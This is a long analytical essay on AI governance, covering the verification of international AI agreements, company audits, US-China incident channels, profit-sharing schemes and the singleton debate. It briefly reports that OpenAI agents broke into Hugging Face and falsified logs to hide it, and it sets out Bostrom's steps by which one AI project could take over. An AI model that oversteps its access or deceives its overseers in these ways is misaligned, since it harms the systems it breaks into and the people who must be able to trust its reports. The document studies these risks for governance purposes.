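The idea of a development authority dates from 1946, when a committee advising the US State Department proposed that an international body should own uranium mines and run the dangerous parts of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations, adding that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected it. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were working, and the Soviets wanted the bombs gone first. A leading AI power would face the same timing problem, because it would have to hand over its lead before it knew that the new authority worked.

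No international body today can inspect AI development, control it or enforce rules on it. The nearest thing to a safety agency is a network of government testing institutes. Nine countries and the European Union, but not China, launched it in November 2024 to compare their methods.

GovAI's *International institutions and agreements* lists its later studies of the question, including *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). That paper, by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, proposes a body that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the body would check that the country's rules and supervision met an international standard. Members would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries. The UN's aviation agency similarly audits how well governments supervise their airlines, rather than auditing the airlines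 itself. A simpler alternative, described in LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, is for one country to regulate alone and rely on the effects abroad. The European Union does this by applying its AI Act to foreign companies that sell in Europe, but this gives it no control over foreign governments' own projects.

### How verification became a technical subject

Dafoe mostly treated verification as a question about institutions. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and more than fifty co-authors, turned it into a list of things to build. It focused mainly on companies, which had published many statements of principle without giving outsiders a way to check whether they followed them. Its ten recommendations included institutional measures, such as third-party audits and a shared record of AI incidents. Others were about software, such as audit trails that would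 let an investigator reconstruct how a developer built a system and what the system did. The paper also recommended hardware work, including more precise accounting of the compute a project uses.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a system that one country could use to check another's AI training. Each AI chip would occasionally store a hash of the weights it was working on. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Anyone who later receives the file can confirm that it gives the same hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Inspectors would examine chips at random, and the owner would have to show that each hash came from a training run it had declared. The owner could keep its weights and data on its own machines.

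Shavit's system depends on chips that report accurately even when their owner tries to falsify the reports. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment extract the secret keys the server uses to prove what it is running. Rivals may also fear that the chips could be used against them. In July 2025, after American politicians proposed that exported chips should report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors. Nvidia denied that they did. Chinese officials would presumably be just as suspicious of an American chip that reported to foreign inspectors.

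*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification, all of which a cheater would have to get past. One consists of security features inside AI chips, two consist of monitoring devices outside them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes.

The layers of verification that rely on people have worked when nothing else did. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes the case of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in breach of the convention, and defectors exposed the program.

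Also in 2025, Harack and colleagues examined several possible agreements in the Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*. They concluded that there were workable ways to check some of them, even under pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. The main exception was detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A soldier can change the software on a drone in minutes, and no army wants its rivals to take its drones apart. The report also found that early investment in verification could make later agreements cheaper and less risky to sign. If that is right, governments that wait for better relations before funding the research will have fewer agreements to choose from when relations improve.

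### A check on large training runs, step by step

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^27 operations, about twice the largest known run, unless it passes a joint safety test. Baker and colleagues analysed methods that could be combined to check compliance, including network taps, electrical sensors and re-running selected work.

Each country first declares every data centre that has more than a few thousand advanced chips and lists the number of each type. The other country checks the list against sales records, satellite pictures and electricity use. The operator of each data centre also declares its work as it happens, for example that a certain group of chips spent Tuesday answering customers' questions. It gives the inspectors hashes of the code, data and weights involved, so that it cannot change its account later.

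Inspectors then install network taps, devices that record the data passing between groups of chips. Thousands of chips training one model together have to exchange results constantly, whereas chips answering customers' questions mostly exchange data within small groups, so heavy traffic between groups is a sign of undeclared training. Separate sensors measure how much electricity the chips use, which gives a rough idea of how hard they worked and whether the operator left something out of its declaration.

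Finally, the inspectors pick short stretches of the declared work at random and run them again on a separate computer that both countries have examined. If the declaration is true, the results should match what the taps recorded. The computer reports only whether they match, so the inspectors never see the weights. If a fraction f of the declared work is false and the inspectors re-run k stretches, their chance of finding at least one false stretch is

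1 − (1 − f)^k

Inspectors who check 44 randomly chosen stretches of a data centre's work have a 99% chance of catching an operator who lied about 10% of it. They need to check 459 for the same chance of catching one who lied about 1%. Both numbers are small for a data centre that does millions of such stretches.

An operator hiding forbidden training in a declared data centre would have to invent permitted work that produced the same traffic and the same results when inspectors reran it. It might be easier to use chips the country never declared. At the H100 speeds assumed earlier, a run of 10^27 operations would take 100,000 chips almost a year and draw more than 125 megawatts before cooling. Newer chips would need less time and power.

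Hiding that many chips is hard but possible. The smuggling case that US prosecutors announced in December 2025 involved perhaps 5,000 chips, if they cost about $30,000 each. But Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. China also makes its own chips, so Nvidia's sales records would not show how many it has. The two countries would also have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve.

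Engineers have not yet built much of this. Baker and colleagues wrote that the technologies still needed substantial research and testing. Each country would have to be sure that the taps recorded everything and did not leak its secrets. Rerunning work is also difficult, because the same calculation does not always give exactly the same result. Chips round numbers, so the result depends on the order in which they add them. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab gave a language model the same prompt 1,000 times, with settings that should have produced identical answers, and got 80 different ones. After its engineers rewrote some of the calculations, all 1,000 answers matched, though the model ran more slowly. It will be harder to get the same consistency from thousands of chips whose owner may be trying to deceive the inspectors.

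A limit on training is also among the easier rules to check, because training at this scale needs many chips. The 28 mechanisms that MIRI's team catalogued are for restrictions on AI research, which is harder to check because people can do it in small experiments and partly in their heads.

### Checking a company

A government has far more power over a company in its own country than over a rival state. It can demand documents, search offices, fine executives who lie and protect employees who report them. California's SB 53, for example, forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to let staff raise concerns anonymously. But auditors often have a vaguer question to answer than arms inspectors do. An inspector enforcing a limit on training counts operations, while an auditor may have to judge whether a company's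 safety work is good enough.

Laws have begun to require this kind of checking. Illinois passed a law in 2026 on independent audits of large AI developers. The European Commission may now evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can demand access to the model to do so. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which many developers have signed, also calls for outside evaluators to test the riskiest models, with some exceptions. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for external auditors too, but no court can enforce it.

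Rules of this kind need some way to check the auditors themselves. California's answer is a registry of auditors. Financial auditing shows why one might help. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from advising it, so it had good reason not to upset its client. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board that registers the auditors of public companies, inspects their work and can bar them. An AI registry could do something similar if the state uses it to remove bad auditors. Otherwise, a developer can still pick the most lenient auditor on the list. AI auditors also have fewer established standards to work from than accountants, who have had more than a century to agree on what proper accounts look like.

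Some companies have promised more than occasional audits. In his September essay, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and that Altman promised OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator can see unreleased models and watch decisions as people make them. This would help with the complaint that outside testers get only a few days with a finished model.

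Embedding evaluators in companies would also give outsiders evidence that they could not get from documents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. An auditor who relied on those logs might have been misled even if everyone at OpenAI was honest. But unless a law or contract gives embedded evaluators more power, the company decides what they see and whether they may publish it, and they cannot stop a release. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may also start to see things the company's way. Bank regulators, who station examiners inside the largest banks, have long worried about this.

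Brundage now leads a nonprofit that works on audits of AI companies. Its proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), sorts audits into four levels by how much confidence they justify. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that companies already allow. The highest would be reliable enough for an international treaty, because it could rule out serious deception by the company. Domestic audits could give inspectors practice with methods they would later need abroad. These audits would not be enough on their own to verify a treaty, since a government that wanted to cheat could order its companies and auditors to cheat too.

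### Checking a rival state

No treaty gives one country the right to check another's AI development. The most important talks so far, between the United States and China, have been about warnings instead of limits. On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

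Trump and Xi agreed in Washington later that week to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session in November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it AI.

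An incident channel is a modest step, but Cold War rivals took a similar one before they limited any weapons. In September 1971, eight months before they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The agreement needed no inspectors, because both governments wanted to avoid a war that neither had intended. Governments would have a similar reason to report an AI agent that accidentally broke into another country's systems. An honest warning helps the country that sends it, so in Dafoe's terms neither side has much to gain from cheating. But a government has more reason to stay silent if the warning would reveal a secret project, and nothing in an incident-channel agreement would expose its silence.

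The channel also cannot work until each government knows what its own companies are doing. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. US federal law imposes no general duty to report serious AI incidents, though California and the EU have their own reporting rules. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

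Both governments have talked about going further. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would resemble the early work of Dafoe's safety agency, but would not involve an agency. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what these would be or how they would apply.

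Bessent described a more specific result on American television, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions and that AI should not authorise major operations on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. Volný's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned only keeping AI under human control, with no specific limits on military systems. It also notes that Biden and Xi had made a narrower pledge in November 2024, to leave decisions about using nuclear weapons to people.

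According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even someone in the same room would find it hard to distinguish a commander who approves every target a machine suggests, without looking closely, from one who makes real decisions. Harack and colleagues also thought that rules about weapons would face the worst political obstacles. The most specific promise the two leaders have made about AI is therefore one of the hardest to check. Researchers know most about checking rules such as limits on large training runs, which are not known to be on the agenda.

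The two governments planned to hold the next session of the dialogue on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September summit may already have achieved close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. New American limits on renting advanced chips through data centres abroad fit his view.

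Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong, held after the 30 November calls to slow down, gave a clearer idea of what might be acceptable. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on the forum, describes them as opposed to slowing AI development but open to working with the United States on safety. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. His proposal would supply the domestic reports that Triolo thought the incident channel needs, without either country having to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

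## Sharing the benefits of advanced AI

Countries that are far behind in AI have little reason to accept limits or inspectors unless they get something in return. Barnett and Scher therefore listed benefit-sharing as a possible incentive to join an agreement. The founders had other reasons for asking who should gain from advanced AI. In the AI politics part of his agenda, Dafoe asked how AI would affect jobs, wages and inequality, and in the ideal governance part he asked whether people could commit now to sharing wealth that nobody yet has.

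Dafoe thought AI was very likely to widen the gap between rich and poor people, and probably between rich and poor countries. A digital product costs almost nothing to copy, so one company can serve most of the world, as Google does in search. He expected AI to create many more such products and to replace middle-income jobs. If machines eventually did nearly all the work, most income would go to the people who own the machines, and ownership is much more concentrated than the ability to work. Countries might also compete for AI companies by cutting taxes, which would leave less money for people who lost their jobs. Dafoe asked whether governments could negotiate a global tax system to prevent this.

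He noted that automation might already be affecting politics. In surveys from 17 European countries, people whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to support redistribution. Other studies linked exposure to automation with votes for radical-right parties in Europe and for Trump in 2016.

### Why share at all

Bostrom and colleagues named three properties that policy on superintelligence should have in order to distribute the gains well, only one of which depends on how large the gains are.

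Universal benefit is the principle that everyone alive when superintelligence arrives should get some share of the gains. The argument for it is that even a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would be exposed to the risk of extinction without having agreed to it. She could not be compensated if it happened, so fairness requires that she also benefit if things go well.

The case for magnanimity depends on the size of the economy. If a tiny fraction of the world's resources could satisfy a value that hardly anyone opposes, somebody should make sure that it does. Bostrom and colleagues imagined an economy so large that 5% of its output would give every person $40,000 a year. The world economy of 2017 would have to grow 50 to 75 times, or double about six times. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so this would take about two centuries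 at the old pace, but they thought advanced AI could make growth much faster. In such a world it might hardly matter whether a very rich state gave 0.1% or 10% of its income to everyone else, as long as it gave something.

Continuity means avoiding unnecessary upheaval in who has what. AI could concentrate wealth, or reshuffle it so much that people could predict little about their future position from their present one. Either change would hurt people who had made plans, and a policy that limits both lets people rely on pensions, contracts and safety nets.

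Bostrom and colleagues also gave a reason to reach an agreement early. Nobody knew who would build advanced AI first, and an extra dollar is worth less to people the richer they are, so most people would benefit from an insurance scheme in which the eventual winners share their gains. Dafoe concluded that people might be able to commit to redistribution while they did not yet know who would be rich. They would also mind the cost less because it lay far in the future. By the same reasoning, a commitment should become harder to obtain as the winners become easier to guess.

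### The Windfall Clause

Bostrom used the phrase "windfall clause" in *Superintelligence* for a company's promise to share enormous profits from AI. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer, told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that people at the Future of Humanity Institute had been excited about the idea but had done little with it, partly because they were unsure whether company directors could legally agree to it. He started work on that question as an intern in the summer of 2018.

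The result was *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a detailed proposal for companies to sign contracts to donate part of their profits if those profits ever became a large share of the world's output. Because the threshold is a share of world output, it rises as the economy grows. The obligation would rise in bands, like an income tax, and O'Keefe and colleagues offered this schedule as an illustration.

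| Annual pre-tax profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit within the band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

*The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a company that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is projected to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion of profit, 1% of the next $2,412 billion ($24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). In total, it owes about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

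The 1% band would give the company and the recipients practice before much money was at stake. Small payments would also make it harder for the company to argue later in court that it had never meant to be bound. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach this band. World output is now around $117 trillion, so payments would begin at a profit of about $117 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned more than that in 2025 and would have owed a few hundred million dollars, well under 1% of its profit.

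Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors may give to charity if they reasonably believe that the gift benefits the company. For guidance on what is reasonable, Delaware courts look to the tax rules, which let a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. A large windfall payment could exceed that. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company made it. They compared it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from the options, but they would not have seemed excessive when he received them.

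"The Windfall Clause" estimates the expected cost by supposing that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Using a 10% discount rate, it puts the cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. This calculation takes off a tenth of the value for each year of delay. The usual method, which divides by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion. A large technology company could still afford that, so the paper's legal argument still holds.

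But the argument works only while a windfall is unlikely. If the chance rises from 1% to 20%, the expected cost rises twentyfold, and directors will find the gift less attractive and harder to justify. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised this and called the project time-sensitive. No AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. Some legal work continued after 2020, including a series of posts on whether the clause would hold up in seven common-law jurisdictions. According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, the author of the series shelved the project in 2023.

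### Objections to the clause

Many people would prefer governments to tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues agreed that taxes have more democratic legitimacy and may be easier to enforce, and noted that a private contract cannot stop a government from taxing. But they thought it would be easier to persuade a few companies to sign a contract than to persuade a legislature to pass a tax, and they worried that a company with trillions of dollars could lobby against any tax proposed later. A tax also mainly helps citizens of the country that collects it. Someone in Azerbaijan would probably get nothing from an American corporate tax, whereas a contract can direct money anywhere.

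Others objected that the clause would discourage investment. Suppose a project returns 20% a year before tax and the company pays corporate tax at 25%, which leaves it with 15%. It would keep 11% in the band where the clause takes 20% of profits, and only 5% in the top band, where the clause takes half. Many investors would turn down a risky project at 5%. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that such profits are too improbable to affect decisions today, and that a little less incentive to innovate might be acceptable when other people bear part of the risk. Their reply is reasonable for a company deciding whether to sign, but it applies less to one already in the top band and deciding what to build next.

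Investors might also prefer companies that have promised nothing, which would give those companies more money to compete with. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that a company could donate non-voting shares and raise new money by selling other shares with a prior claim on profits. This protects new investors but leaves less for whoever receives the donated shares.

O'Keefe and colleagues worried mainly that a company would avoid enforcement by finding a way around the contract. It could not easily move profits to a subsidiary if the contract counted the subsidiaries' profits too. Nor would it gain much by selling its AI to a company that had not signed, because the sale price would count as profit. A harder problem is that a company earning several percent of world output might be powerful enough to manipulate courts and lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed giving the recipients access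 to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit, but admitted that no contract could guarantee the rule of law.

A promise to share might also make a race safer by lowering enmity, as defined in the 2013 racing model, because losing to a company that will share its profits is less bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Mueller and Harack, 2021) added the clause to a related model and found that companies gain by joining in a wide range of cases, and join more often when the competition is more dangerous. The finding is encouraging, but real companies have had six years to join and have not.

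### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a similar promise before O'Keefe and colleagues published their report. It had begun as a nonprofit in 2015 and later decided that it needed billions of dollars to build advanced AI. In March 2019 it created OpenAI LP, a company that capped returns for investors and employees. Any returns above the cap would belong to the nonprofit, which controlled the company. OpenAI (2019) capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected lower caps in later rounds. It thought that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe investors and employees.

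A limit of 100 times is very high. TechCrunch pointed out that someone who invested $10 million would have to earn $1 billion before the nonprofit received anything from that investment. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that July, was not part of the first round, and that later investors would have different caps. OpenAI negotiated those caps privately. The Economist and The Information reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI had not discussed this change publicly. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would pass 600 times within ten years.

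In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which its nonprofit would have given up control of the company. It reversed that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. In September OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the nonprofit would receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. Taylor valued the stake at about $130 billion in the announcement, *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), and said that the nonprofit would receive more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone. The nonprofit now owns about 26% of the company, and Microsoft owns 27%, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*.

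OpenAI no longer caps its investors' returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds ordinary shares, and that all shareholders now gain in proportion when the company's value rises. The Foundation still controls the company, which is now a public benefit corporation and so has to consider its stated mission and the interests of other people as well as its shareholders' returns.

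Whether the Foundation gained from the exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. OpenAI did not publish the total of its investors' caps, but suppose for illustration that it was $1 trillion and that investors were paid first. If the company produced $1 trillion for its owners, the Foundation would receive $260 billion from its 26% stake, compared with nothing under the old arrangement. If the company produced $10 trillion, the Foundation would receive $2.6 trillion, compared with $9 trillion under the old arrangement. The Foundation would receive the same amount under either arrangement if the company produced about $1.35 trillion. This calculation ignores extra shares for the Foundation and any dilution when the company sells shares to new investors.

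The Foundation therefore comes out ahead if OpenAI's returns are ordinary and loses most if they are extraordinary, which is the case the cap was meant for. This fits Dafoe's expectation that people agree to share more readily while they are unsure who will be rich. Investors gave up little by accepting the cap in 2019, when few people expected OpenAI to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but by 2025 it was an obstacle to raising money. However, a cap rising 20% a year might never have paid out anything, and $130 billion in shares is more than almost any charity has. State officials could also bargain on the nonprofit's behalf because it was a charity with a legal claim, whereas a company that had only published a principle about sharing would have had no legal obligation to share.

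The Foundation decides who benefits from its share, and almost all of its directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began. The Decoder reported that the Foundation planned to support open health datasets, scientific projects and work to make society more resilient to AI. These may help many people, but they give no individual a right to anything, so they fall short of universal benefit as Bostrom and colleagues described it. O'Keefe and colleagues had wanted recipients or their representatives to have some say, perhaps through elections or a right to sue, but OpenAI's arrangement gives the general public neither.

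### Public wealth funds and taxes

Sam Altman proposed a public version of profit-sharing in a 2021 essay. Large companies would transfer shares worth 2.5% of their value every year to an American fund, which would pay money and shares to every adult. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund, which would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. Anthropic published a list of policy options in October 2025, grouped by how badly AI might disrupt the economy. The options for the most severe cases included national wealth funds with stakes in AI, while those for more moderate cases included taxes on computing or on AI output.

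Governments already run large funds of this kind, usually from oil revenue. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, and Norway's fund is worth more than $1 trillion. A fund that owns AI companies would have to be enormous to replace anyone's wages. If it held 10% of companies worth $20 trillion and spent 3% of its value a year, the rate Norway's fund uses as a guideline, it could pay out $60 billion a year, or about $175 for each American or $7 for each person in the world. The founders assumed an economy dozens of times larger than today's when they argued for magnanimity, and a fund set up now would mainly be a way to claim a share of that economy if it arrives.

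Giving away shares has one clear advantage over the Windfall Clause, because a company's value can rise long before it makes a profit. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it was still losing money, so a rule based on profits would have collected nothing from it. O'Keefe and colleagues had considered basing payments on market value, but noted that a company could then owe money in a year when it made none. Giving away shares avoids this problem.

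The evidence on jobs is less dramatic than the founders' scenarios. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford reported in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. That same year, the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption of the American job market as a whole. If AI mostly harms particular groups of workers, unemployment insurance and training would reach them sooner than a dividend to everyone. A wealth fund makes more sense as insurance against wages falling across the economy, which nobody can yet confirm or rule out.

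Dafoe's question about tax competition has received a partial answer. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, though AI was not the reason. The United States later objected, and in January 2026 the participating countries exempted American multinationals from the main rules. Since most of the leading AI companies are American, the agreement will do little to help other countries tax them.

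### Profit, access and control

The founding texts often used the word "benefit" without saying what people would receive. People can share the money that AI earns, the use of AI systems, or the power to decide what developers do with them. *Democratising AI* (2023), which Dafoe co-wrote, treats profits, use, development and governance separately. It also argues that profits should be shared because generative AI gets much of its value from centuries of human writing and art, a reason the earlier texts had not emphasised.

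Companies can share access, profits or control without sharing the others. When OpenAI gave people in India a free year of one of its paid ChatGPT plans in late 2025, it shared access but none of its profits, and it gained users. In 2023, Anthropic gave a trust whose members own no shares the power to choose some of its directors, which shared a little control and no money. The Windfall Clause would share only profit, and O'Keefe and colleagues accepted the criticism that it would leave advanced AI in private hands. They thought the question of who should control AI was harder and left it to others.

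A 2025 GovAI report on international benefit-sharing by Claire Dennis and colleagues distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to build AI, such as computing power, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the revenue from them. The choice matters for safety because chips and model weights help a country develop its own AI, which may be what it wants most, but also spread the abilities that an agreement might be meant to limit. Money does not spread these abilities directly, although a government could spend it on chips. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty involved a similar exchange, in which most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons in return for a promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology. Several of them have complained ever since that the nuclear powers did not keep their promises.

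Actual offers have been small. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked in February 2026 for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with AI skills, data and affordable computing. That is less than 1% of what the $5 trillion company in O'Keefe and colleagues' example would give away in one year. A country that depends on access to foreign AI can also lose that access without any say. The countries affected by Biden's short-lived rule on chip exports had no vote when his officials wrote it or when Trump's withdrew it.

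## A single dominant power: the singleton and the later debate on power concentration

A company's promise to share its AI profits means little if the company becomes too powerful for any court to enforce it. Bostrom and Dafoe also considered a more extreme outcome, in which one government, company or AI system gains control of the whole world. The scenario behind this question, in which one AI project suddenly leaves all others behind, lost support between about 2017 and 2020, and the question is usually said to have faded. Since 2024, however, researchers have returned to the question of who could use AI to seize power, within countries as well as internationally.

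### How one project could take over

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control important matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise left people alone. Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, partly because people had already moved from small bands to chiefdoms, states and international organisations.

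His book *Superintelligence* describes how AI could bring this about quickly:

1. An AI system becomes good enough at AI research to do most of the work of improving itself.
2. It improves so fast that it reaches superintelligence before any rival project catches up.
3. The lead gives the project, or the AI itself, a decisive strategic advantage, for example through new weapons or the ability to break into any computer.
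4. Whoever has the advantage uses it to stop everyone else from catching up.

Bostrom wrote the second step as an equation:

rate of improvement = design effort / resistance

Human engineers supply design effort at a fairly steady rate, so a system that they improve gets better by a similar amount each month. If the system does the work itself, its effort grows as it improves. With constant resistance, its ability then doubles at regular intervals, and its advantage over a rival on the same path is

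2^(lead / doubling time)

Much of the later debate was about how fast AI would improve, because that determines how much advantage a lead gives. A project with a six-month lead would be 64 times as capable as its rival if ability doubled every month, but only about 1.2 times as capable if it doubled every two years.

### A safeguard and a danger in the same agenda

Dafoe began his technical section with how quickly AI might advance, because if many abilities arrived at once, there would be little point in studying their order. He suggested that tasks that look different might depend on one common ability, so a breakthrough in one would bring the others with it. He also noted that technological progress is usually gradual and uneven, and named respected researchers on both sides of the question. He thought a decisive strategic advantage was more likely if AI favoured attackers over defenders,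 or favoured whoever acted first.

In his section on ending a race, he asked whether one or several racers could "stabilise" the world alone without risking catastrophe. Stabilisation meant preventing anyone from using technology that could destroy the world. He then wrote that the part on ideal governance discussed the desirable properties of "a candidate world hegemon", but that part never mentions a hegemon. The closest he comes there is to remark that safety might require a concentration of power and ask which arrangement would infringe least on other values.

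Bostrom and colleagues gave a reason to want a single dominant power. Superintelligence might help somebody discover a weapon that could destroy humanity and that almost anyone could build cheaply. Stopping every possible builder might take drastic surveillance or control of the technology, so they wanted somebody to be able to take such measures in time if catastrophe would otherwise follow. One way to prepare was to favor kinds of AI development that "empower some actor with a decisive strategic advantage", which the actor could use if necessary.

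Three pages later they listed the same advantage among the dangers, because its holder might determine the whole future. They thought most people would rather have guaranteed power over their own life than a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. The expected number of lives is the same, so people with this preference have a reason to want power widely distributed.

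Bostrom had seen the difficulty in 2005. If one country adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can leave, and other countries can overtake it or show it a better example. Under a bad world government, people would have nowhere else to go and no other country to learn from, and surveillance might make that government permanent. An actor strong enough to stop a doomsday weapon would also be strong enough to become such a government, and the 2018 paper did not explain how to get that protection without that risk.

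### Why the argument lost ground

As early as 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted that one project would gain a decisive advantage, in an online reading group on Bostrom's book (Katja Grace, *Superintelligence 7*, 2014). He argued that a team with a budget of $1 billion that became 1,000 times as productive would still produce only $1 trillion a year, less than the world spent on its armed forces. He also thought a government was more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to steal the world's. He agreed that very fast progress could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took other people by surprise. Grace, who ran the group, pointed out that until a system does most of the work of improving itself, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which must then be advancing at a similar speed.

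Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already have transformed the economy and armed forces. The first superintelligent system would then face stronger competitors than it would have in 2018. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in one. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so his "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

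AI Impacts, Grace's research project, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It found ten events that each moved some measure further than a century of earlier progress would have. One was the first nuclear weapon, whose explosive power per kilogram was thousands of times that of earlier explosives. Such jumps are rare, but the nuclear case is the most relevant to world domination.

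Ben Garfinkel criticised the classic arguments for relying on abstract ideas about intelligence that fitted poorly with how developers train AI. In 2020 he recalled that, over the previous three years, people in his circle had become much less confident that AI would advance in a sudden leap, although many of the arguments for gradual progress could have been published ten years earlier. Another researcher remembered staff at leading organisations saying by the summer of 2017 that Bostrom's picture was out of date, and thought opinion had changed mainly because newcomers held different views. If so, the change is weak evidence that the original argument was wrong.

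Eric Drexler, at the Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether advanced AI would be a single system that could take over. In a 2019 report he described it as a large collection of services, each designed for a limited task, including developing new services. AI research could then speed up enormously without any one system improving itself or having plans of its own. On this account no AI would seize power by itself, but the people who control the services still could.

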